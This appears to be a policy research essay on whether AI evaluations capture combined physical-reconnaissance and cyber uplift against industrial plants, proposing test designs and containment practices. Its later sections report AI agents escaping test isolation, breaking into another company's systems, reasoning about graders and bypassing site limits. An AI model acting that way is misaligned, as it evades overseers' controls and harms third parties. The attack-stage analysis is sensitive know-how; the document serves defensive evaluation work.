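A common complaint is that evaluators test models mostly with text and capture-the-flag tasks. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) called such tasks the most common way to test the hacking ability of language models. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists 43 public documents from 2023 to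 2025 that describe cyber evaluations. By the Forum's labels, nearly half used capture-the-flag tasks, only 2 measured uplift in people, and most of the others were sets of questions or coding problems.

The complaint that current tests miss the combined uplift is now out of date. In 2026 researchers connected agents to real industrial controllers and tested models on thousands of photographs. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network that had passed a security design review. The institute did not plant a way in, so the models had to find their own. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs with its safeguards off.

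A narrower complaint still holds, because no public test appears to require a model to learn about a site from pictures, maps or sensors and then use that knowledge to attack computers there. CritBench comes fairly close, because its models read files about a substation's equipment and also operate an imitation device, but it scores these as separate tasks. Anthropic's tests of intelligence targeting stop once the model has found or identified a person. The Forum lists reconnaissance among the skills evaluators test, but uses the term to mean collecting published information about a target or exploring its network.

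One practical reason for this gap is that a general-purpose test has no particular target, so it has no site for a model to learn about. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 questions that an attacker might plausibly ask a chatbot. Only three were about reconnaissance and none were about getting into a network, partly because good questions on these subjects depend on the exact target.

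Governments or developers may have run combined tests in secret. If so, the public record is incomplete, but the people who decide whether to release a model may already know the results.

### Whether site knowledge is what stops attackers

Stuxnet shows that site knowledge can be a bottleneck, but one unusual operation can't show how often it is. Rodriguez, Popa and their DeepMind colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The experts estimated how many days each stage would take a Google security specialist of average skill working without AI, and the researchers converted those days to dollars using a salary of $500,000. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

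| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Building the attack software | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Acting on the final objective | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivering the software | 4 | 8.3% |
| Communicating with it | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installing it | 2 | 3.2% |

Reconnaissance comes second, which supports the premise. But it was below 10% in six of the 13 attacks, even though the researchers had chosen attacks with exceptionally high impact.

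These figures probably understate physical reconnaissance. The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. If the dollar averages are too, then reconnaissance, at an average of $44,800, totals about $580,000 across all the attacks, and the estimate for Stuxnet can't be more than that. Yet the reported Dutch operation alone involved a front company, a recruited engineer and about three years of work. The experts may have counted mainly work done at a computer. Only one or two of them made the original estimates for each attack, so the averages are also rough.

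The premise is therefore strong for an isolated plant with unusual equipment and weak for equipment that anybody can reach over the internet. The intruders who spoiled food in European supermarkets in autumn 2026 apparently did not need to study the buildings. An evaluator who worries mainly about such attacks has little reason to test physical reconnaissance.

### Whether models ease the bottleneck

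Attackers try to use AI for reconnaissance. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The reconnaissance uses they list include research on defence organisations, targets' infrastructure and public databases of targets' staff. The list doesn't show how often the answers helped, and none of these uses involved interpreting a picture of an industrial plant.

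Evidence about what models can do also suggests, but doesn't prove, that current tests miss the combined uplift. The best models can identify where a photograph was taken about as well as expert players of geolocation games, and they read substation files accurately. But no public test has measured whether they can work out from a photograph how a plant's process behaves, as Langner did with the screens at Natanz.

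A sceptic can reply that AI cannot replace a person on site. A model can interpret a photograph, but somebody has to take it, and somebody may have to get close to the equipment or recruit a person who works there. How much this matters depends on what the site's owner has already published. Iran broadcast film of its control rooms, so analysts could learn a good deal about Natanz without collecting anything on site. If a plant's owner releases no pictures, collecting the information is the hard part, and the biology trials suggest that AI helps less with hands-on work than with analysis.

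States with good intelligence services also need less help, but their gains could still matter. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled attackers, although such attackers may be able to do the most harm. Slightly raising a state's chance of successfully attacking a power station might add more expected damage than greatly raising the success rate of beginners.

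Lukošiūtė and Swanda raise the deeper objection that a model's skill at a task is not a measure of risk. A risk assessment also needs to estimate how often attackers would use the skill and how much harm would follow. For example, researchers showed that language models write persuasive phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Lukošiūtė and Swanda think writing the emails was probably never what held attackers back.

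A second example comes from image recognition. Thousands of papers cover adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so that a model misreads them, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the mathematical methods in those papers to cause harm. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask. Skill at reading site photographs could also go unused if attackers find it easier to bribe an employee or pick a less protected target.

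Part of this objection is out of date. By late 2026, several governments had warned of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, so attackers have clearly adopted AI for hacking. They don't appear to be using it for physical reconnaissance, at least in public cases, so the objection still applies there. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge a good counterargument, which is that nobody can reliably predict which skills attackers will take up, so testing many of them provides early warning. Measurements are more useful to defenders when they are made before attackers adopt a skill.

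### A chain of four stages

The claim about the joint gain is partly arithmetic. Suppose an attack on an isolated plant has four stages, and that the attackers must succeed at all of them. They have to learn enough about the site (a 50% chance), get their software across the air gap (10%), take control of the industrial equipment (30%) and produce the physical effect they want (40%). All of these probabilities are invented. If they are also independent, the chance of overall success is:

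*P* = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.006, or 0.6%

Now suppose that AI can raise the chance of learning about the site to 80% and the chance of taking control to 90%.

| AI helps with | Overall chance | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60% | |
| Site knowledge | 0.96% | 0.36 points |
| Control of the equipment | 1.80% | 1.20 points |
| Both | 2.88% | 2.28 points |

The separate gains add up to 1.56 points, so the interaction effect is 0.72 points, nearly a third of the joint gain. In general, if AI multiplies the chance of success at one stage by *a* and at another by *b*, the interaction effect is *P*(*a* − 1)(*b* − 1), where *P* is the chance of succeeding at both stages without AI. Here *P* is 0.6%, *a* is 1.6 and *b* is 3, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.72 points. The effect is zero if AI helps with only one stage.

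Even with both kinds of help, more than 97% of attempts fail, mainly because of the air gap, which AI does not affect in this example. If AI made the other three stages certain, the overall chance of success would still be 10%. If it made only site knowledge and control of the equipment certain, and the final stage stayed at 40%, the overall chance would be 4%.

Crossing the air gap is also a tighter bottleneck here than gaining site knowledge. Improving a stage that already succeeds half the time can at most double the overall chance of success, while improving one that succeeds a tenth of the time can multiply it by up to ten. An insider who raised the chance of crossing the air gap from 10% to 20% would help the attackers more than AI's help with site knowledge does in the table. Evaluators assessing a model's danger to isolated plants should therefore ask whether it helps attackers get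 in as well as understand what is inside.

An evaluator who knew the starting probabilities could get 2.88% by multiplication, without running a combined test. In practice, evaluators don't know them, because benchmark scores measure how well a model does on a set of tasks, not how likely a particular attacker is to succeed at a particular plant.

The choice of measure also matters. The DeepMind framework mainly measures the cost of an attack, which is the sum of the costs of its stages. Using its average figures, AI that made reconnaissance free would cut the cost of an attack by 19%, and AI that made the attack software free would cut it by 36%. Making both free would cut it by 55%, the sum of the two savings, so there is no interaction effect on cost. But a group with half the original budget could afford the attack only if both stages became free. Help with two stages can therefore let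 new attackers afford an attack even when the savings only add up.

### When the stages depend on each other

Multiplication gives the right answer only if success at one stage doesn't affect success at the others, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

An operator who is careless about one safeguard is likely to be careless about others. Suppose half of all plants are lax, with an 80% chance that attackers learn enough and a 50% chance that they then take control of the equipment. At the other, strict half, the chances are 20% and 10%. The averages are still 50% and 30%, but the overall chance of success is 0.84% instead of 0.6%, with almost all of the successes at lax plants. Multiplying the averages would therefore underestimate the danger at lax plants and overestimate it at strict ones.

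Skill at intrusion can also replace site knowledge, as it did for the PLCBench agents that learned by trial and error. If a model could take control 90% of the time whether or not the attackers had studied the site, the site stage would no longer affect the result. The overall chance would be 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 3.6%, and help with photographs would not raise it. A cyber test alone would then measure the whole gain, which is the strongest argument that separate tests are enough. The argument is weaker for an isolated plant, where an agent may be unable to watch how the equipment responds.

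Mistakes can also carry over from one stage to the next. A model that misidentifies a machine in a photograph may go on to write software for the wrong machine. When the stages are tested separately, the evaluator supplies correct site information for the later stage, so this error can't carry over. If relying on the model's reading of the site cut attackers' chance of taking control from 90% to 60%, their overall chance of success with both kinds of help would be 1.92%, hardly better than the 1.8% from help with control alone.

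OpenAI faced a version of this problem within cybersecurity when it evaluated GPT-5.6. The model could find flaws and build parts of an attack, but OpenAI rated it below the company's Critical level because it could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself. Good results on those separate tasks would have overstated the model's ability to complete an attack.

If separate tests show the same two improvements, the overall chance could still be 1.92%, 2.88% or 3.6%, depending on how the stages affect each other. Separate tests therefore don't determine the joint gain, which could be larger or smaller than an evaluator would calculate from them. The premise that it is larger is too strong.

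### What developers count as a cyber threshold

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that state in advance which capabilities will lead them to add safeguards or restrict a model. The Frontier Model Forum collected six developers' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The table contains paraphrases of the thresholds from three of those developers.

| Developer and level | What the model has to be able to do |
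|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to carrying out cyber operations on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated attacks that cause destruction |
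| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

None of the three mentions images, sensors or physical access to a site, and neither do the thresholds of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks may still cover blended attacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the amount of harm, so it could include a cyberattack that became possible because a model had interpreted pictures of the target. OpenAI's High level fits less well because it concerns scale. Attackers would have to study each isolated plant separately, so help with one might not let them attack many.

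Anthropic has since replaced the policy that contained its threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyzes a substantially revised version from February 2026, says that early versions set fixed capability levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put the matching safeguards in place. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has sections on risk reports and their external review. Such reports could cover combined uplift even if no threshold specified it.

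The Forum also recommends bottleneck assessments, which test whether a model does a critical task much better than other available tools. It names five critical tasks: planning an attack, discovering unknown flaws, writing complex malware, extending access within a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. Site reconnaissance could count as planning, which includes collecting information on particular targets. The Forum also advises developers to consider how these abilities interact and might amplify the risk. The same reasoning supports a combined test, but the Forum applies it to a list of almost entirely cyber skills.

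The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to identify systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. Developers must consider four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the same steps and sets risk tiers for the same four risks. Neither has a category for physical reconnaissance, so a developer would probably have to assess a blended attack as cyber offence. Omissions in company frameworks may also spread to regulation, since California, New York and the EU have used such frameworks as a foundation for their rules, according to GovAI.

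### What a further test could change

Threshold findings affect decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. On that basis, the company paused internal work with the model where that work did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

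OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further steps, including a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the company's largest planned training run of that type. These steps are harder to attribute to the threshold because the cyber rating was only part of the reason for them. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems.

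On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence the company described consisted of tests of software attacks, including expert-led work on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI did not mention any test of reading images or gaining physical access to a site.

Astra is already rated Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a combined test could not raise its rating, but it would check for a different danger from the one already known. OpenAI still tests models that have reached Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on evaluations for the Critical cyber level. A cyber test of a successor, however, shows only whether the known danger has grown.

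A combined test could change the scope of the safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a question about a machine in a photograph may not look like a cyber request. If a combined test showed that answers to such questions made intrusions much more likely to succeed, a developer could monitor for conversations or accounts that combined them with cyber requests. The result might still be hard to act on, because plant engineers ask the same questions for legitimate reasons.

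For other models, the choice of test depends on who is likely to use them. A model that is good at interpreting industrial images but only moderate at hacking could stay below every cyber threshold, yet it might still supply what a skilled criminal group lacks. Evaluators could detect this with a separate test of site analysis in which the participants are skilled hackers, so they wouldn't need a combined test. No such test has been published, so evaluators lack a test of this component as well as a test of the combination.

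Plant owners and regulators might also use the result. For example, evidence of a large joint gain could lead the NRC to update its design basis threat. They could use it whether or not an AI developer has crossed its own threshold.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend assessing the risk before building an evaluation, to avoid testing skills that matter little in practice. For example, the invented attack's overall chance of success with both kinds of help was between 1.92% and 3.6%, depending on how the stages interacted. That whole range is above 1% and below 5%, so a regulator who would act above 1% should act without a combined test, and one who would act only above 5% doesn't need the test either. The test is worth running if the regulator's limit falls within the range and the other probabilities are known well enough for the difference between the two estimates to be meaningful.

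## Ways to design and safely run a combined test

Evaluators can choose from at least five designs for a combined test, drawn from published work and standard statistics. No public study appears to have used any of them to test physical reconnaissance together with cyber intrusion. The ratings below are rough judgements because nobody has compared the designs on the same problem.

| Design | What it can show | Cost | Realism | Main hazard |
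|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests joined by a model | A range for the joint gain | Low | Low | Little beyond that of the separate tests |
| One cyber task, varying information | How much site information helps an agent | Moderate | Real controllers, but no staff or guards | An agent that leaves the test |
| Two-factor trial | How two kinds of help combine for people | High | Moderate | Participants gain skills |
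| Expert-scored plans | Whether AI improves planning | Fairly low | Low, since nobody carries out the plan | The plans themselves |
| AI-assisted red team | What AI adds against a working organisation | Very high per attempt | High | Harm at a real site |

### Joining separate tests with a model

The cheapest design is to calculate the chance of a whole attack from success rates in separate tests, as in the four-stage example, without running a combined test. Google DeepMind's researchers did something similar with costs, using experts' estimates for each stage of past attacks.

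Such calculations usually assume that the stages are independent, but evaluators can bound the result without that assumption. If attackers succeed at one stage with probability *a* and at another with probability *b*, their chance of succeeding at both is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, and at least *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative.

| Site stage | Intrusion stage | Lowest joint chance | If independent | Highest joint chance |
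|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 80% | 90% | 70% | 72% | 80% |

The limits are much narrower when both rates are high. As models improve, separate tests could therefore become a better guide to the combination, if both rates describe the same attackers.

Even these limits can fail if the intrusion test supplied correct site information that real attackers would have got wrong. Evaluators could check for this with a small extra experiment, running the intrusion test with the model's own description of the site in some runs and the correct description in others. If the success rate hardly changed, mistakes about the site would matter little.

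### Changing what an agent can see

A second design keeps the cyber task fixed and changes only the information the agent receives. The nearest published result comes from PLCBench, in which agents tried to push simulated plants into unsafe conditions through real industrial controllers.

Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of the live readings. The richer version added intermediate physical variables, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent behaviour. The agents still did not receive a map of the controller's stored values or a copy of its program.

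The comparison used two of the four controllers and three of the four plants. With five models and three repetitions, that made 90 runs in each condition. The researchers chose these two controllers because the agents had always read data from them successfully, so communication problems would not obscure the effect of the readings.

| What the agent achieved | Ordinary readings | Richer readings |
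|---|---|---|
| Obtained valid data from the controller | 90 | 90 |
| Got the controller to accept a new value | 90 | 89 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 86 | 89 |
| Kept the plant in a warning condition for 5 seconds | 69 | 78 |
| Held the full unsafe condition for 30 seconds | 38 | 57 |

Among runs that changed a relevant value, the share that reached the goal rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. This is an increase of 20 percentage points, or 45% relative to the starting rate, although Zhou and colleagues call it "an increase of about 20%". Across all 90 runs in each condition, success rose from 42% to 63%. This second comparison is safer because the richer readings could have affected which runs changed a relevant value.

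If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall gain is about 7 to 35 points. The result is weak evidence about other equipment, since the runs covered only two controllers and three plants. Several kinds of information also changed at the same time, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

The agents in PLCBench received numerical process readings while they were acting. Physical reconnaissance mostly supplies information in advance, and somebody has to interpret it. At an isolated plant, an attacker might have no live readings at all. PLCBench is therefore good evidence that process information can matter a great deal after an agent has gained access, but it doesn't show that photographs would supply that information.

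Evaluators could adapt the design by giving the agent no site information in some runs, a correct written description of an invented site in others, and only pictures of that site in the rest. Suppose the agent succeeded in 30% of runs with no information, 50% with the description and 45% with the pictures. Correct site knowledge would then raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the agent would gain 15 of those points by interpreting the pictures itself. If it succeeded in only 25% of runs with pictures, its mistakes in reading them would have left it worse off than having no site information.

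The software controller helped agents in another way, by giving them a single common interface. Half of its runs reached the goal after changing a relevant value, compared with 54.7% on the physical controllers. The easier interface apparently helped agents get in but not reach the goal afterwards. But the two groups are not quite comparable, because only the two most successful models ever read data from the harder physical controllers. No runs combined the common interface with the richer readings, so the experiment can't show how the two kinds of help interact.

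### Assigning two kinds of help separately

A two-factor trial is designed to measure the interaction between two kinds of help. Researchers randomly assign participants to four groups. One group gets help interpreting site images, one gets help with the cyber task, one gets both, and one gets neither. All four groups attempt the same complete task. The success rates below are invented.

| | No cyber help | Cyber help |
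|---|---|---|
| No vision help | 10% | 30% |
| Vision help | 15% | 55% |

Vision help alone raises the success rate by 5 percentage points from a 10% baseline, and cyber help alone raises it by 20. If the gains added up, the group with both would succeed 35% of the time. It succeeds 55% of the time, so the interaction effect is 20 points.

An evaluator who expected the gains to multiply would forecast a success rate of 45%, because vision help raises success by a factor of 1.5 and cyber help by a factor of 3 (10% × 1.5 × 3). The result, 55%, is still 10 points higher, so the two kinds of help reinforce each other more than multiplication predicts.

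The choice of forecast can change the sign of the interaction. If the group with both had succeeded 40% of the time, the result would have been 5 percentage points above the additive forecast and 5 below the multiplicative one. Researchers should therefore choose between the additive and multiplicative scales before they see the data.

No published trial appears to have separated AI help in this way. The closest proposal, from CSIS, is to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. That would show who gains most, but it would only measure the model's help as a whole.

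Separating help with physical reconnaissance from help with cyber intrusion is difficult because the same model can usually provide both. Researchers could let one group upload images and give another an agent that runs commands, but a participant with only the agent could describe a picture to it in words. The researchers would need to restrict what each tool answers, or check the records afterwards to see how often participants used a tool for the kind of help it wasn't meant to provide.

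### Why an interaction takes a larger trial

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size. A main effect is the gain from one kind of help, averaged over participants with and without the other kind.

Let *n* be the number of people in each group, and let σ² be the variance of one person's result, assumed equal in all groups. Let *m*₀, *m*ᵥ, *m*ᶜ and *m*ᵥᶜ be the observed success rates with neither kind of help, vision help, cyber help and both. The main effect of vision help averages two differences:

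½[(*m*ᵥ − *m*₀) + (*m*ᵥᶜ − *m*ᶜ)], with variance σ²/*n*

The interaction subtracts one difference from the other:

(*m*ᵥᶜ − *m*ᶜ) − (*m*ᵥ − *m*₀), with variance 4σ²/*n*

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, because averaging the two differences cancels some of their random error, while subtracting one from the other combines it. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

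With the invented rates, a trial with 80% power and a 5% significance level would need about 133 people per group, or 532 in all, to detect the 20-point interaction. Detecting a main effect of 20 points would take 34 per group, or 136 in all. RAND's hacking trial had 157 participants. A trial of that size, split into four equal groups, would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the interaction.

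Showing that the result exceeds the multiplicative forecast is far harder, because the comparison depends on ratios between low success rates, which small samples estimate badly. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 55% and 45% is 0.20, and by the usual approximation, detecting it would take about 3,500 people per group, or nearly 14,000 in all. This is a serious drawback because an evaluator who has results from separate stages would normally multiply them. A realistic trial could show that the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, but it probably could not show that the multiplicative forecast is wrong.

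Money is another obstacle. The eight-week biology trial cost $1.9 million for 153 participants. At the same cost per person, a trial with 532 participants would cost about $6.6 million, although computer-based work should need less equipment and supervision.

Agents are much easier to test in large numbers than people. PLCBench's 240 runs took 118 hours of controller time, or about half an hour each. At that rate, 532 runs would take under three days on four controllers, and 14,000 would take about ten weeks. Evaluators could switch the agent's access to images and cyber tools on and off separately. But repeated runs of one model measure how much that model's results vary, not how much different people would gain from using it.

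### Plans that experts score

In a planning exercise, participants write down how they would approach a task and specialists judge whether the plan could work, but nobody carries it out. The studies of written virus-recovery plans did this in biology. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer had models plan attacks on industrial networks, but tested the plans against network monitors instead of relying on specialists' judgement alone.

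Participants in a combined test could receive pictures and documents about an invented site. Experts would separately score their understanding of the site, the cyber part of their plan, and the plan as a whole. Separate scores would show when two competent halves don't fit together, which a single total might hide. For example, the cyber part might assume equipment that the site doesn't have.

Scores from a planning exercise shouldn't be taken as success rates, because results on written plans differed from results in the laboratory in the biology studies. A planning exercise can still find failures at low cost. If AI doesn't help people understand the site on paper, a more expensive test of the same skill is hard to justify.

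The experts also have to agree with each other, and simple percentages can make their agreement look better than it is. Suppose two experts each call 10% of plans workable. If each picked those 10% at random, they would still agree on about 82% of plans, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. If they actually agreed on 85%, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be only 0.17.

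Experts may recognise AI-written text, which could affect the scores they give. Researchers can reduce this by having every participant fill in the same short form. The completed forms are sensitive even when the site is invented, because a good plan may contain reasoning that applies to real sites. The researchers would therefore need to store the forms securely and publish only the scores.

### An AI-assisted arm in an authorised exercise

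Red-team exercises are the most realistic option, but they are hard to turn into an experiment. If one team tests a site without AI and a second team then tests the same site with AI, the first visit may have alerted the staff. If the teams test different sites, one site may be easier to enter. The finance programmes complete too few tests to average out these differences.

A simulated plant avoids the first problem because researchers can reset it. The closest public case is the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's (PNNL's) work in the summer of 2025 on a simulated water treatment plant that it runs for CISA. Its researchers built software that turned plain-language instructions into sequences of actions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 use it to reproduce attacks. When one of their tools failed, Claude found another known method for the same purpose.

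According to Anthropic, PNNL estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. Apparently no second team did the same work by hand, so the estimate depends on the researchers' view of how long manual work would have taken. It is also unclear whether the three hours include building the software.

A more practical design might use AI only in the research before a test. Under the EU's rules for financial firms, outside researchers finish a report on the target before the intrusion begins. Two groups could write such reports about the same firm from public information, one with AI and one without. The firm's control team, which already knows about the test, could check both reports against the facts without knowing which group had used AI. The intrusion would happen only once, under the usual rules. This would measure how much AI contributed to the reconnaissance, but not how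 much that contribution helped the attackers.

### What evaluators changed after July 2026

Any test that uses a capable agent needs stronger containment than evaluators used before the summer of 2026. That July, agents left their intended bounds during cyber tests at both OpenAI and AISI. OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, while AISI had deliberately allowed its agents internet access.

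AISI had wanted its tests to resemble a real attacker's conditions. It concluded that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed for live use, and had not told the agents how they could use the internet. It now requires a specific justification for internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block an action.

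Hard or broken tasks worsened the agents' behaviour in both cases. Some of AISI's agents wrongly believed that no permitted solution existed, although others misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these tasks contributed substantially to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI is now training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is impossible.

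This is especially relevant to a combined test, which could easily become impossible by accident. If the pictures omit a detail that the cyber task requires, an agent might look for it somewhere else. A combined test would need both a trial run with a fully informed script, as in PLCBench, and a human expert to confirm that the pictures contain enough information.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. These organisations should run cyber tests without internet access by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, and confirm that each task is solvable. A monitor that knows the permitted scope should watch the run and end it if the agent goes outside that scope.

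Anthropic also recommends giving agents instructions instead of assurances. For example, a prompt should tell an agent not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no internet access. In earlier incidents, Claude was told it had no internet access when it did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into another company's systems. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

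OpenAI says that under its new response, the people who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fully automatic shutdown is a later goal, although Fortune (2026) describes an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve an alert in time. Half an hour could be a long time in a test with physical equipment, since the median successful PLCBench run needed only a few dozen actions. Such a test would need a separate cut-off that the agent cannot control.

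Containment still needed work in October, when Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Invented sites and isolated equipment

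A combined test should use an invented site, so that neither the questions nor the answers concern a real one. An invented site also makes scoring easier, because the evaluators know everything about it and it can't have been in a model's training data.

Using a fictional target is not enough to protect real systems. In a test by the security company Irregular, a fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), a model then attacked the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Evaluators can check invented names against real ones, but the network should also block contact with real systems in case they miss a match.

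Photographs of a real plant create a similar problem, because a model may recognise the place even if evaluators change its name. Evaluators could instead photograph a mock-up or generate images by computer. Generated images may be easier to interpret than real photographs, or contain mistakes that confuse a model, so evaluators would first need to compare results on both using harmless subjects.

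Much real reconnaissance involves searching the internet, which a sealed test can't allow. Evaluators could instead supply a fixed library of invented documents and images, including irrelevant ones, so that the agent still has to choose what to use. This would test how well the agent selects and interprets material, but not whether it can find material on the open web. CSIS argues that safe tests can't and shouldn't reproduce sensitive real systems perfectly, and that evaluators should state the resulting limits.

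PLCBench shows how to keep some realism in the equipment. Zhou and colleagues owned the controllers and ran them on a network with no route to the internet or to any working plant. After each run, an automated system restored the controllers and simulation and confirmed their state, because one agent's changes could otherwise endanger or distort the next run.

### Independent scoring and staged disclosure

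Agents may try to get a high score without doing the task, so they should not be able to access the scoring system. In OpenAI's July incident, agents looked for answers outside the test and reasoned about how the grader worked. PLCBench recorded its evidence outside the agents' environment and scored it with fixed rules, so the same records always get the same score.

A combined test would need two independent records, one of what the agent concluded about the site and one of what happened to the equipment. Otherwise, an agent that misread every image but succeeded by trial and error would appear to have benefited from them.

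Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark material could help attackers as well as defenders. Their planned release separates what others need to check the findings from what would let someone repeat an attack.

| Planned for release | Withheld |
|---|---|
| The framework and process models | Working credentials and live network addresses |
| Scoring rules and cleaned prompts | Runnable attack scripts |
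| Results for each run, and in total | Exact sequences of successful commands |
| Shortened timelines of selected runs | Complete records of attacks on particular targets |

They also plan to release a software-only version so other researchers can repeat the method without the physical controllers. Outsiders will be able to recalculate the published figures, but they can't fully check the hardware runs without the withheld records. An independent reviewer with confidential access to those records could check the runs.

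Evaluators can also release findings in stages. AISI informed GitHub, the software platform its agents had used, before publishing its account, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved in its October cases, then published without naming the agencies. For a combined test, evaluators could first give the details to the model's developer and the makers of affected equipment, then publish the size of the joint gain without revealing which information produced it.

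### Who could run a combined test

The simpler agent experiments don't require a national laboratory. University researchers in China and the UK built PLCBench with four commercial controllers, and could in principle add images of a fictional plant. But unless a developer gave them special access, they would probably have to use models with their ordinary safeguards on, and refusals could make a capable model look weak.

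National laboratories have larger industrial testbeds and staff who can work with sensitive information. Anthropic says neither it nor PNNL could have done the water plant work alone, because Anthropic had the model and PNNL had the expertise and equipment. Anthropic had also worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate nuclear risks. These partnerships are good precedents for a combined test, although a developer that helps design a test of its own model has an interest in the result.

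CSIS recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, coordinate tests for different kinds of attacker, working with CISA, several federal departments, national laboratories and independent experts. CSIS also wants Congress to fund secure cyber ranges and access for independent evaluators. In the UK, AISI already tests models with some safeguards disabled and commissioned RAND's trial with human participants, so it has experience with both parts of the method. However, its July incident shows that this experience does not guarantee containment.

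Outside specialists embedded at a developer as assessors could see models and internal results that others can't. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which has studied why AI did or didn't help novices in the laboratory, is also one of Anthropic's evaluators.

OpenAI's current embedded assessments do not cover combined physical and cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors and describes their work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*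 describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. A combined physical and cyber test would need a new agreement, more time, and equipment that an AI company's offices are unlikely to have.

Access may also be narrower than the word "embedded" suggests. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Assessors running a combined test would need the same right, because without that explanation readers could not tell whether a small measured gain was due to a weak model or a test that left out part of the attack.
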